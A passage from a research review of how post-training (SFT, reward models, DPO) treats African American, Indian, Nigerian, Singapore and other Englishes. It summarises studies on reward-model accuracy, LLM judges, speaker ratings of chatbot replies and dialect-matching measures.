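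The results are also oddly uniform. All ten models had a higher loss on the British version of every sentence pair, although Nayeem and Rafiei found that some British forms, such as words ending in *-ogue*, are about as common as the American ones in the pretraining text. The post-trained versions had been through every stage, so the comparison can't separate the effects of SFT and preference tuning.

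The best evidence that SFT data affects who benefits comes from other languages. Ryan and colleagues found that 13.1% of the Tülu 2 SFT data was not in English, although its creators had meant to train an English model. Tülu improved at extracting answers from a passage in six of nine languages, but its performance in Bengali, which had just 71 examples in the data, fell by 8.2%. Zephyr was trained on UltraChat, which is 99.9% English and has no Bengali, and it got significantly worse in six of the nine languages. These declines follow the contents of the SFT data fairly closely. The Mistral models' word-game results showed no such declines.

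The same might hold for varieties of English, but Ryan and colleagues worked with finished models and couldn't vary one part of the training at a time. A direct test would fine-tune one base model on two sets of examples that differ only in how much Indian or Nigerian English the users' questions contain. Speakers of those varieties would need to write the test questions in matched versions, and the questions would have to be easy enough for the base model to get a fair number right before fine-tuning.

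## How do reward models score nonstandard English?

In experiments that track models through post-training, preference tuning changes the dialect gap less than SFT does. It could still harm dialect speakers, because in RLHF the reward model determines which answers become more likely. Reward models are somewhat worse at picking the better of two answers when a program has converted the text to AAE. They also score the standard English version of a text much higher than the converted one, but this difference is smaller and inconsistent when people wrote the AAE. It is still unclear how much either problem affects models trained with these scores.

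### Rule-made AAE

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models from 2023 and 2024, with about 2 to 20 billion parameters. They started from RewardBench, a benchmark in which each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. People chose the better answer for some items. For others, the benchmark's makers treated a strong model's answer as better and a weaker model's as worse. The researchers removed items with computer code, which the dialect rules would have broken, and kept 1,843.

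They then used two programs to convert the prompts and both answers into AAE. VALUE applied ten rules of AAE grammar, and PhonATe respelled words to reflect AAE pronunciation. A reward model gets an item right if it gives the better answer the higher score. On average, the 17 models got 78% right in standard English and 74% right in AAE. Every model did worse in AAE, by one to seven points, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. Guessing would get 50%, so the models lost about a seventh of their advantage over chance.

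Some of the new errors would matter to a user. When the prompt asked in standard English for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model correctly scored a refusal above the answer "1234". When the prompt and refusal were both in AAE ("What my partner iPhone PIN?"), the model scored "1234" higher.

Mire and colleagues also compared each standard text's score with that of its AAE version. They report the result as Cohen's *d*, here the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. All 17 models gave the standard versions higher scores on average, with *d* ranging from 0.44 to 1.03. If the differences follow a bell curve, the standard version scores higher in about 67% of pairs at the low end of that range and 85% at the high end.

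All 17 models scored standard replies higher than AAE replies even when the prompt was in AAE, so a mismatch with a standard prompt can't alone explain the low scores. The effect sizes ranged from 0.34 to 0.85 and averaged 0.57, compared with an average of 0.62 when the prompt was standard. A user who writes in AAE therefore barely reduces the penalty on AAE replies.

The results were different for human-written text. Mire and colleagues had 17 reward models score 2,365 pairs of texts, mostly AAE tweets and their human translations into standard English. Nine models significantly favoured the AAE version, six favoured the standard version and two showed no clear preference. The table shows seven of these models. A positive effect size means the model favoured standard English, and an asterisk marks a change in accuracy that is *not* significant.

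| Reward model | Accuracy, standard | Change in AAE | Effect size, rule-made text | Effect size, human-written text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 20B | 89% | −4 | 0.78 | −0.05 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 88% | −5 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 82% | −7 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 79% | −2* | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 74% | −5 | 0.47 | −0.65 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 72% | −5 | 0.48 | −0.49 |
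| Qwen1.5 7B Chat | 70% | −6 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

RM-Mistral had the strongest preference for standard text but lost only two points of accuracy, while BTRM had a much weaker preference and lost seven. Across all 17 models, the preference and the loss of accuracy had a correlation of roughly −0.2, so a model that penalizes AAE heavily isn't necessarily worse at ranking AAE answers.

### A penalty for AAE or for strange spelling?

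The rule-generated text often looks strange. PhonATe turned "person" into "pussen" and "information" into "infermation". In one item the better answer became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", which is hard to read. When AAE-speaking linguistics students rated PhonATe's output on social media posts, they gave it 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but 3.01 for sounding natural. Long, formal chatbot answers probably sound even less natural after conversion, since few people write phrases like "the unauthorized use of someone else personal information" in AAE.

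Another measurement by Mire and colleagues makes the spelling explanation more likely. They used a classifier that estimates how closely a text resembles tweets from largely African American neighbourhoods. The rules raised the estimate for RewardBench's better answers only from 0.06 to 0.10, yet the penalty was large in every model. In the human-written pairs, the estimate was 0.19 for the standard versions and 0.39 for the AAE ones, but the effects went in both directions. This pattern is hard to explain if the penalty is mainly for AAE, although the classifier learned from tweets and may be insensitive to AAE in long answers.

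The rules can also damage one answer in a pair more than the other. Mire and colleagues list eight items that reward models got right in standard English and wrong in AAE. In three of them, the program respelled many words in the better answer but changed nothing in the worse one, which is "1234", "22.5" or a one-line refusal in standard English. The researchers selected these eight examples, so we can't tell from them how often this happens, but one could check by measuring whether accuracy falls most on items where the two answers differ greatly in length.

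*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) started from real AAE tweets instead of rule-made text. It reports that all six language models tested gave standard continuations a higher probability than AAE ones, even after an AAE opening. Grammar triggered this preference more strongly than other features did. These probabilities aren't reward scores, but many reward models start out as language models, so some of the preference could carry over.

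The human-written texts came without prompts, so Mire and colleagues left the prompt empty, which makes it unclear what the scores on this test mean. Length, politeness or resemblance to chatbot prose may affect a score more than usual when there is no question to answer. The researchers acknowledge this limit and base most of their conclusions on RewardBench.

The direction of translation also differs. A program converted RewardBench's standard English into AAE, whereas a person rewrote the AAE tweets in standard English. If reward models simply score an original text above a reworded copy, they would favour standard English on RewardBench and AAE on the tweets. This could explain part of the reversal, but not why the six models favoured the standard version of human-written text.

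The results also depend on the type of reward model. Five of the 17 are chat models tuned with DPO, for which the researchers scored a text by how much more probable tuning had made it. Four of these five favoured the human-written AAE, and three of them showed the strongest preferences for it of all 17 models. Of the other 12, which are conventional reward models, five favoured AAE, five favoured standard English and two showed no clear preference. The results therefore don't show that reward models generally favour human-written AAE, because the conventional ones as a group have no consistent preference on text without prompts.

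Another measure makes the results for human-written text look slightly worse for AAE. Mire and colleagues correlated each text's score with the classifier's estimate of how much it resembled AAE. Nine of the 17 models gave lower scores to text that looked more like AAE, and eight gave higher scores. But this measure compares texts about different things. If the tweets that look most like AAE also contain more insults or fewer complete thoughts, a reward model could score them lower for that reason. The paired comparison keeps the meaning roughly constant, so it is better evidence of how dialect affects scores.

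Two experiments would help settle the question. One would respell standard answers as heavily as PhonATe does, but without imitating any dialect, to see how much of the penalty remains. The other, which Mire and colleagues call for, would have AAE speakers write both the prompts and the pairs of answers.

### Changing only the question

Yang avoided rule-made text by using ReDial's questions, which AAE speakers had rewritten. The study covered ten later reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, from three developers. Each one scored the same correct answer twice, once after the standard question and once after the AAE question. If $x_S$ and $x_A$ are the two questions and $y$ is the answer, the measure is

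$$\Delta r = r(x_S, y) - r(x_A, y)$$

Five models scored the answer significantly higher after the standard question, three scored it higher after the AAE question, and two showed no significant difference. The direction of the difference also depended on the task. Averaged over all ten models, $\Delta r$ was +0.43 for programming, +0.04 for mathematics (not significant), −0.08 for logic and −0.14 for planning. Yang concludes that the models have no coherent preference between the dialects.

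Effect sizes for the four tasks were at most 0.25 when pooled across ten models, whose preferences partly cancel. Individual models had larger effects. The effect size was 0.42 in favour of standard questions for one Skywork model and 0.31 in favour of AAE questions for a model from Ai2, an American research institute. These two figures are each model's test statistic divided by the square root of its 1,200 questions. The models also score on very different scales, so the raw averages mostly reflect those whose scores vary most.

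Of Ai2's two reward models with eight billion parameters, the one built on the base version of Llama 3.1 had a $\Delta r$ of +0.41, and the one built on the instruction-tuned version had a $\Delta r$ of −0.19. The starting model can apparently change the direction of the difference, so researchers can't attribute it entirely to the people or models that supplied the preferences.

Yang also scored single tokens as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens that appeared only in the dialect versions of the texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher than tokens that appeared only in the standard versions, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The average effect size was 0.27.

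Yang takes this as a sign that reward models judge isolated words and full texts differently. But it is weak evidence about dialect, because the two lists also differ in meaning and formality. "Calculate", for example, is on the standard list because ReDial contains mathematics and programming problems, and it is a poor answer to the question in any variety of English. A better test would use pairs of words with the same meaning. The published analysis also overstates statistical significance by treating hundreds of thousands of scores as independent, although many come from the same tokens.

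### Which biases can change what a model learns?

Mire and colleagues found a consistent preference for standard English on text generated by rules, whereas Yang found small preferences in both directions. The results are compatible because Yang changed only the dialect of the question, while Mire and colleagues changed the answer as well. This difference determines whether a bias can affect training.

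Suppose that a reward model gives every answer to a prompt $x$ an extra amount $c(x)$, which may be negative, and that $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. It might subtract three points from every answer whenever the user writes in AAE. In the RLHF optimum, the probability of each answer becomes

$$\pi'(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)+c(x))/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y')+c(x))/\beta}}$$

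The factor $e^{c(x)/\beta}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the sum below it, so it cancels:

$$\pi'(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}} = \pi^*(y\mid x)$$

The model learns the same answers with or without the offset, even if training never reaches the optimum. The offset adds the same $c(x)$ to the reward for every reply to $x$, so it doesn't favour any change in the model's behaviour. It can make training noisier, which is one reason training methods usually subtract a typical score for the prompt first.

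The preference data can't determine the offset either, because the offset cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. A reward model could fit human choices perfectly in both dialects and still have a $\Delta r$ of any size. A reward model with a $\Delta r$ of zero on correct answers could also rank wrong answers above correct ones whenever the question is in AAE.

Suppose a model has only two possible answers, one correct and one wrong, initially gives each a 50% probability, and trains with $\beta = 1$. After training, the probability of the correct answer is $\sigma(r_{\text{correct}} - r_{\text{wrong}})$, so any amount added to both rewards cancels and only the difference between them matters.

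| Prompt and reward model | Score of correct answer | Score of wrong answer | Correct after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 2 | 1 | 73% | +23 |
| AAE prompt, both scores three lower | −1 | −2 | 73% | +23 |
| AAE prompt, scores closer together | 1.5 | 1 | 62% | +12 |
| AAE prompt, answers in the wrong order | 1 | 2 | 27% | −23 |

The three-point offset does no harm, although it looks like the most serious bias. If the scores are closer together on AAE prompts, AAE users gain less from preference tuning. If the reward model ranks the answers in the wrong order, tuning makes the language model worse for them.

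The accuracy results from Mire and colleagues reflect cases where the reward model ranks two answers in the wrong order, so these errors don't cancel. Suppose that the two scores are always one point apart and that the reward model ranks the answers correctly for 78% of standard prompts and 74% of AAE prompts. Training then raises the average probability of a correct answer from 50% to 62.9% on standard prompts and 61.1% on AAE prompts, a gain of 12.9 points for standard users and 11.1 for AAE users. Some individual answers get worse, but AAE users as a group would do worse only if the reward model were right less than half the time. The lowest accuracy on AAE text in the study was about 64%, so on these figures the likely harm is a smaller gain. Real training involves many possible answers and unequal score differences, so the size of this effect is only an illustration.

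The lower scores for AAE replies to AAE prompts don't cancel out either, because the AAE and standard replies answer the same prompt. If a model produced both kinds of reply, training it with such a reward model would push it towards the standard ones.

An offset can cause harm outside ordinary RLHF. Some developers generate many answers and use only those that a reward model scores above a fixed threshold as SFT data. If every answer to an AAE prompt loses three points, few will pass, and the dataset will contain less AAE than the original prompts. Keeping the best answer to each prompt avoids this problem.

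Chatbots usually reply in standard English, so a reward model typically has to compare two standard English answers to an AAE question. Neither study tested this case, which is probably the most important one. Mire and colleagues measured accuracy only with both answers in the same dialect as the prompt, and Yang scored correct answers without comparing them with wrong ones. Adding a wrong answer to each ReDial question would fill this gap. If reward models judged answers to the AAE and standard versions equally accurately, the errors on RewardBench would matter much less for current chatbots.

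### Does the bias reach the tuned model?

A biased reward model doesn't always produce a model with the same bias. Ryan and colleagues examined the reward model behind Starling, one of the chat models in their word-game experiment. They collected 554 questions from the online forum Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and answered each question with each of 181 countries. The reward model scored every answer, and the researchers averaged each country's rank across all the questions. They reversed the ranking for negative questions, such as which country people never want to visit.

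The resulting ranking of countries closely matched Americans' opinions of them. Its rank correlation was 0.93 with a 2017 Gallup poll and 0.85 with a 2023 poll, where 1 would mean an identical order. Among the countries in the polls, the reward model placed Britain, Canada and Japan near the top and Afghanistan and North Korea near the bottom. The model was trained on preferences supplied by GPT-4, so this match did not require American annotators to have ranked the training answers.

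Ryan and colleagues then ranked the countries by the probability the language models themselves assigned to each finished answer. Starling's ranking had little in common with its reward model's. It closely resembled the rankings of its base model, Mistral, and of other models built on Mistral, so tuning had hardly changed how these models ranked the countries.

The cancellation argument can't explain this, because all 181 answers respond to the same question. The researchers suggest that questions about countries rarely came up in training, so the reward model's ranking had no chance to affect the results. In RLHF, a reward model affects training only through the answers it scores. The comparison also uses two different measures, a reward score and a probability, which might have lowered the correlation somewhat.

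Dialect bias might fail to spread for the same reason. AAE prompts are rare in preference data, and a model that never writes AAE produces no AAE answers for the reward model to penalize. But a penalty on informal or unfamiliar wording could apply to prompts of every kind, so it has many more chances to change a model than an opinion about flags does. Kou and colleagues found that DPO updates favour matching a user's British or Australian spelling over matching AAE or Singapore English, which hints at this effect.

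The Starling result does not show that tuning leaves a model's opinions unchanged. In the same study, Ryan and colleagues compared models' answers to 245 questions with survey answers from seven countries. Before tuning, Llama 2 agreed with Nigerians 2.5 points more than with Americans. The tuned version, Llama 2 Chat, agreed with Americans 3.5 points more. However, this shift may come entirely from SFT rather than from a reward model.

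None of the studies here ran the experiment needed to find out whether dialect bias spreads from a reward model to the model trained with it. Researchers would have to train the same model twice, using two reward models that differ only in how accurately they rank answers to AAE prompts, and then test both versions in SAE and AAE.

### Who supplies the preferences?

A reward model learns from people's choices between answers, so its errors may come from the people who made those choices. OpenAI published the demographics of the contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT, but Ryan and colleagues note that most human-written preference datasets since then have not included this information. Mire and colleagues mention one exception, PRISM, which records participants' backgrounds in detail. Even with detailed records of nationality and ethnicity, researchers couldn't tell which varieties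 of English someone speaks, since an African American annotator may or may not speak AAE.

Human annotators could create a bias in two ways. They might mark down an answer because it contains AAE. Mire and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were more likely to label AAE tweets as offensive, and note that people who don't speak AAE often hear it as rude. Annotators might also misunderstand an AAE prompt and choose the answer to a question the user didn't ask. These misunderstandings would do harm even if the annotators weren't prejudiced, and the errors wouldn't cancel out.

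Both explanations require annotators to have seen AAE. Mire and colleagues could examine at least some of the training data for 13 of the 17 reward models. The classifier described above put the data's average resemblance to AAE between 0.05 and 0.08, about the same as for RewardBench's standard answers. The simplest explanation for the lower accuracy may be that the reward models were trained on very little AAE, whatever their annotators thought of it.

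Hiring more AAE speakers would therefore help most if developers also gave them AAE prompts to judge. If every prompt and answer is in standard English, they can express their views on content but can't use their knowledge of AAE.

Many preferences now come from a single model such as GPT-4, which replaces thousands of separate human judgements. An error the model makes consistently will appear throughout the data, while mistakes that only a few human annotators make partly average out.

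Reward models may also give higher scores to wording that resembles what they or related models produce. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models are sensitive to the writing style of particular model families, and it warns that RLHF can then reward familiar phrasing instead of quality. Since chatbots write mostly standard English, a preference for their style would put AAE text at a disadvantage even without a specific bias against AAE. Such a preference would also be consistent with the large penalties on respelled RewardBench answers, which look nothing like normal chatbot output.

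### Models as judges

When a model supplies preferences, it usually sees two answers together. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects dialect bias. They used 2,019 pairs of AAE tweets and standard translations, which also make up most of the human-written set that Mire and colleagues scored. Three post-trained models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, politeness and articulateness, first one at a time and then in pairs.

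The AAE tweets did worse on nearly every trait even when the models rated them one at a time. Effect sizes for articulateness were between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three models. The differences generally grew when the models rated both versions side by side. The average effect size rose by about 52% for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. The increase isn't universal, because other versions of Llama showed smaller side-by-side effects than the Llama model in the main experiment.

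These results make the mixed reward scores harder to interpret, because the three models consistently rated AAE lower on mostly the same tweets, while some reward models scored it lower and others higher. One possible reason is that the models in the trait experiment were asked directly about intelligence or politeness, while the reward models were given no question. Another is that scoring texts separately hides a bias that a side-by-side comparison would reveal. Conventional reward models score each answer separately, so the side-by-side result applies more directly to models like GPT-4 when they label preference data. But Kondapally and colleagues asked about traits of tweets, not which of two answers is more helpful, and a model may apply different standards when judging helpfulness.

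Studies of whole languages find a similar contrast. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports that when models compare answers in two languages, most favour the English one, and the language of the answer matters more than that of the question. How predictable the text is to the model explains only part of this. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) had models score the same content in different languages, one text at a time. Trained reward models gave English the lowest scores, while general-purpose models used as judges gave Hindi and Hebrew the highest. A low average score for one language doesn't mean that its speakers get worse answers, because an offset shared by all answers cancels when they are compared, as with AAE prompts. Comparisons between two answers to the same question are more informative.

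AI judges can also let style affect their scores when told not to. Jadhav (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, gave two models 180 student responses that varied in grammar errors, informal language or non-native phrasing but were equally correct in content. Both models marked essays down significantly for all three changes, even though the prompt explicitly told them not to. The effect sizes ranged from 0.64 to 4.25. These changes aren't dialects, and style is a more natural thing to grade in an essay than in a mathematics answer. A developer who relies on an instruction to keep an AI judge fair would still need to test whether the instruction works.

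There is much less evidence on Indian, Nigerian and Singapore English. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) used rules to turn statements into ten English dialects and asked three small models to judge how toxic they were. All three did best on standard English, but they were only about two to four points less accurate on the dialects on average. Their agreement with human judgements was below 50% overall, so they were poor judges of standard English too.

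In these studies, the only reward model figures for Indian and Singapore English come from the single-token test. Yang found that Singapore English tokens scored higher than standard ones, with an effect size of 0.40, while the difference for Indian English was close to zero (0.03). One Skywork model strongly favoured the standard tokens over the Indian English ones, by 0.57. All of these tokens come from rule-generated text, and they share a problem with the AAE tokens because the words on the two lists mean different things.

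The closest evidence for Nigerian English comes from *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), which tested how ten models described speakers as possible neighbours, roommates and tenants. Nine of the ten associated Nigerian Pidgin more strongly with negative adjectives in the tenant scenario, but only three did so for standard Nigerian English, and none did in the other two scenarios. If preference judges behave similarly, averaging the two varieties under the label "Nigerian" would hide most of the difference between them. A proper test would have Nigerian speakers write questions in each variety, then check whether reward models still choose the better of two standard answers.

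## How do tuned models reply to dialect speakers, and what do those speakers want?

Tuned chatbots answer almost every dialect speaker in standard English, and in open models both SFT and preference tuning tend to make such replies more common. It is less clear that replying in standard English is itself harmful. In two studies, Black Americans mostly preferred standard English from a chatbot in formal settings or in writing, and they disliked exaggerated AAE most. Wrong answers do harm in any style, though, and one audit found that Amazon's shopping assistant gave more of them to questions in AAE, Indian English and Singapore English.

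### Ten Englishes and ChatGPT

*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT's replies to writers of ten varieties of English. It tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced, so the results are historical. But native speakers wrote all the messages, and other native speakers of the same variety judged the replies. Few later studies have done this.

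The researchers collected about 50 everyday messages in each variety. They used personal letters for Indian, Nigerian and several other Englishes, Reddit posts for standard American and British English, tweets for AAE, and text messages for Singapore English. For each variety they picked ten distinctive features, such as the missing article in the Kenyan "All I wish you is happy stay", and counted them in the messages and in GPT-3.5's replies.

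| Variety | Features in messages | Features in replies | Share kept | American spelling, messages → replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 295 | 230 | 78% | 47% → 52% |
| Standard British | 291 | 210 | 72% | 4% → 33% |
| Indian | 73 | 12 | 16% | 0% → 36% |
| Nigerian | 44 | 5.5 | 13% | 2% → 45% |
| Kenyan | 90 | 9 | 10% | 4% → 38% |
| Irish | 26 | 1 | 4% | 1% → 27% |
| African American | 63 | 2 | 3% | 2% → 11% |
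| Scottish | 37 | 1 | 3% | 0% → 26% |
| Singapore | 40 | 1 | 3% | 1% → 14% |
| Jamaican | 51 | 1 | 2% | 1% → 23% |

(The half feature is an average of two people's counts.)

The British figure is misleading because eight of the nine British features that survived in the replies are also grammatical in SAE, so a model that wrote SAE to everybody would keep most of them. Spelling is a better test. About 45% of British users' messages had distinctively British spelling, but only about 5% of the replies did.

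GPT-3.5 kept more features of varieties from populous countries, which Fleisig and colleagues tentatively attribute to larger amounts of training data. The difference could also come from the content of the messages. The features it kept were mostly vocabulary, and often the model had only repeated a word from the message, such as *nyama choma*, a Kenyan dish of grilled meat. Writers who mention local food give the model more such words to repeat, however much of their English was in its training data.

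### How speakers rated the replies

In a second experiment, speakers of each variety rated replies on nine qualities, each on a five-point scale. Each person saw twelve messages with replies. Six were ordinary replies from GPT-3.5, three came from GPT-3.5 after the researchers told it to match the message's style and tone, and three came from GPT-4 with the same instruction.

Speakers of the eight other varieties rated the ordinary replies as 25% more demeaning, 19% more stereotyping and 15% more condescending than American and British speakers rated theirs. They also rated the replies 9% worse on comprehension of the message and 8% less natural, but 10% more respectful. Unexpectedly, AAE speakers rated the replies no worse on stereotyping than speakers of the standard varieties did.

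These percentages probably make the differences look larger than they were. If they are percentages of an average rating, a rise from 1.6 to 2.0 on the five-point scale counts as 25%. More seriously, nobody rated both sides of the comparison. Americans judged replies to Reddit posts and Nigerians judged replies to letters, so some of the difference may come from the kind of message or from how each group uses a rating scale. Giving the same judges each message in two varieties would have removed this doubt.

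Asking the model to imitate the user didn't help. GPT-3.5's imitations scored 6% lower on understanding than its ordinary replies and 9% higher on stereotyping. Speakers rated GPT-4's imitations 10% higher than GPT-3.5's on understanding and 6% higher on both warmth and friendliness, but also 18% higher on stereotyping.

The gap between standard and other varieties narrowed with GPT-4 because its imitations worsened more for American and British speakers, who had been better off. They were 39% more stereotyping than GPT-3.5's for those speakers and 14% more for speakers of the eight other varieties. Fleisig and colleagues didn't test GPT-4 without the instruction to imitate, so the study doesn't show whether its ordinary replies were any better than GPT-3.5's.

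The speakers' comments were more mixed than the averages suggest. One Nigerian was glad that ChatGPT answered "like people like me", but another felt a bit stereotyped. A Singaporean found the "super exaggerated Singlish" in one reply slightly cringeworthy, and one AAE speaker was somewhat disturbed by the idea of a chatbot reproducing AAE at all.

### Measuring whether a reply matches its user

Counting features in replies doesn't show whether the user's own English influenced them. To test this, Kou and colleagues used rules to put each of 287 requests into British, Australian, African American, Appalachian and colloquial Singapore English and into Nigerian Pidgin, alongside a version in SAE. They then collected replies from ten open model lines whose developers had published a version after each stage of post-training.

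One request, about theatre tickets, is written in both SAE and AAE. In the SAE version, the writer's sister "keeps dragging me to the movies", the budget "has been canceled", and the writer asks whether "you" have any tips. The AAE version uses "keep", "been canceled" and "y'all" instead.

The researchers first calculate how densely a text uses a variety's features:

$$D_v(x) = \frac{\text{features of } v \text{ used in } x}{\text{features used} + \text{places where the standard form stands instead}}$$

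The convergence ratio then compares the replies with the requests:

$$\text{CR}_v = \frac{\overline{D}_v(\text{replies to dialect twins}) - \overline{D}_v(\text{replies to SAE twins})}{\overline{D}_v(\text{dialect twins}) - \overline{D}_v(\text{SAE twins})}$$

The bars are averages over all the requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the density is 0.40 in the AAE requests and zero in their twins, and that the replies have densities of 0.03 and 0.01. The ratio is $0.02/0.40 = 0.05$, so the replies differ by a twentieth as much as the requests did. A ratio of 1 would mean they differ just as much. The count leaves out any run of four words that a reply shares with the request, so copying doesn't raise the ratio. The researchers instead count features per 100 words for spelling, Singapore English and Pidgin, because the replies have too few places where those features could occur.

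Not every feature counts towards the ratio. In a reply to the ticket request, *y'all* counts, but the *keep* in "your sister, who keep dragging you" doesn't, because the missing *-s* is one of the features the researchers left out.

The table gives the ratio at each stage for one open model, OLMo-2-7B, and the ratio for five commercial chatbots that the researchers queried in October 2026. Some of the five already had successors by then.

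| Model | British spelling | AAE | Singapore English | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, base | 0.171 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| after SFT | 0.120 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| after DPO | 0.058 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| after verifiable rewards | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| GPT-5.3-chat | 0.187 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.116 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.207 | −0.003 | 0.020 | 0.148 |
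| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.089 | 0.002 | 0.070 | 0.189 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.190 | 0.009 | 0.078 | 0.385 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.191 | 0.007 | 0.119 | 0.502 |

In OLMo-2-7B, British users lost most of the matching they had before tuning, while AAE users had almost none to lose. Because of this floor effect, the small loss for AAE users doesn't show that tuning spared AAE.

The figures for base models also depend on the prompt format, since a base model hasn't learned to hold a conversation. The table uses a format that resembles a chat transcript. When OLMo-2-7B just continued the user's text, its AAE ratio was 0.022 instead of 0.001. Kou and colleagues also tried 225 tweets by AAE speakers, paired with human translations into SAE. On these, the base model's ratio ranged from 0.003 in the transcript format to 0.150 in the format of a finished chatbot. After DPO it was 0.009. So base models barely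 match program-generated AAE, but they may match real AAE enough that post-training could reduce it.

The DPO evidence doesn't have this weakness, because the format stays the same before and after. DPO made models match informal standard English less in all ten lines and British spelling less in nine. Formal requests were the exception, and OLMo-2-7B still answered those more formally after DPO.

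DPO reduced OLMo-2-7B's default use of AAE more than its ability to use it. When told that the user writes in AAE and that it should reply in the same variety, the tuned model used AAE features at 57% of the rate in real AAE text, compared with 1% by default. This measure only counts features, so it doesn't show that AAE speakers would like the replies.

The commercial chatbots also show that the habit isn't inevitable. All five matched British spelling more than OLMo-2-7B did after DPO, and all matched Nigerian Pidgin to some extent. Kimi-K2.5's use of Pidgin varied about half as much as the requests did. But the Pidgin in these replies may not be the kind a Nigerian user writes. *Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?* (Adelani and Shode, 2024) distinguishes Naija, the Pidgin of some 120 million Nigerians, from the West African Pidgin in which the BBC publishes news for several countries.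 The two differ in word order and vocabulary, and the generative AI of 2024 used only the BBC's. Kou and colleagues detected Pidgin by words such as *dey*, *don* and *na*, so a high ratio doesn't show that a reply reads naturally to a Nigerian.

### Does the training favour some users' English over others'?

Two models could both answer everyone in standard English and still have learned different preferences underneath. Kou and colleagues therefore looked at how each stage changes the probability of two replies that differ only in variety. As in the DPO loss, the basic quantity is the change in a reply's log-probability, here taken over one stage and divided by the number of tokens. Call it $\hat r(x,y)$ for a reply $y$ to a request $x$. Let $y_v$ be the reply in the user's variety and $y_{\text{std}}$ the standard one. The matching bonus is

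$$\text{MB}_v = \big[\hat r(x_v,y_v) - \hat r(x_v,y_{\text{std}})\big] - \big[\hat r(x_{\text{SAE}},y_v) - \hat r(x_{\text{SAE}},y_{\text{std}})\big]$$

The second bracket matters because training might make dialect less likely in every reply, whoever is asking. Subtracting it leaves only the part that depends on the user. Here is the ticket request again, with invented changes:

| Request | "your sister, who keep dragging you" | "your sister, who keeps dragging you" | Difference |
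|---|---|---|---|
| In AAE | −0.058 | +0.010 | −0.068 |
| In SAE | −0.040 | +0.010 | −0.050 |

The bonus is $-0.068 - (-0.050) = -0.018$. Training has lowered *who keep* for everyone, and lowered it more for the user who writes that way.

The real AAE bonus for OLMo-2-7B's DPO stage is also −0.018. The bonus is −0.007 for Singapore English, +0.002 for British spelling and +0.001 for Australian spelling, but these three are too close to zero to tell whether they are gains or losses. The researchers are interested in the difference between the average for the two spelling varieties and the average for AAE and Singapore English, which is $0.0015 - (-0.0125) = 0.014$ in favour of the spelling varieties.

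After they adjusted this contrast for the length of each reply and how likely it was before DPO, it favoured British and Australian spelling over AAE and Singapore English in all ten model lines. The pooled contrast was 0.020 nats per token, with a 95% interval from 0.014 to 0.027. Over a 100-token reply, that adds up to 2 nats, or a factor of about seven in how far DPO shifts the odds between the two replies. Users will never see this difference if the dialect reply started out thousands of times less likely than the standard one.

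Most of the contrast comes from a penalty on AAE, not a reward for British spelling. The AAE bonus was negative in nine of the ten lines, while the bonuses for British and Australian spelling were mostly near zero.

There is reason to treat this result with care, because the researchers added the paired test after registering their predictions. The statistical model they had registered gave weaker evidence. Its effect was positive in nine lines but clearly above zero in only two, and the pooled estimate was 0.006, so the true effect could easily be zero. That model had little power with only four varieties to compare, so it doesn't refute the paired test.

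The size of the pooled contrast also depends on the adjustment. Without it, the contrast falls to 0.011, with an interval that starts at zero, and it reverses in the largest OLMo-2 model, favouring AAE and Singapore English by 0.031. DPO made unlikely replies of all kinds more likely in that model, and dialect replies are unlikely to begin with. The adjusted figure estimates the contrast if AAE replies had started out as probable as British-spelled ones. They start out less probable, so the unadjusted figure is closer to what training did to the replies the researchers tested.

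The British and Australian versions differ from SAE mainly in spelling, while the AAE version differs mainly in grammar. A model that learned to accept *colour* but not *who keep* would therefore produce the same numbers without any sensitivity to prestige. As a partial check, the researchers looked at Singapore English particles such as *lah*, which are words rather than grammar. Particles and British spelling had bonuses of opposite sign in seven of the ten lines. This makes a simple split between grammar and vocabulary a less likely explanation, but particles and spelling are also different kinds of features.

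Preference tuning isn't the only source of the contrast. In OLMo-2-7B, the unadjusted contrast was larger at the SFT stage (0.032) than at the DPO stage (0.014), which fits the earlier finding that SFT changes the gap more than DPO does.

The difference in matching between the prestigious and stigmatised varieties shrank during preference tuning in all ten lines, because the matching of British spelling and informal English fell towards zero. The researchers had predicted that the difference would widen most at this stage. After DPO, dialect users got slightly less stiff replies than equally informal writers of standard English in 19 of 24 comparisons, which was also the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

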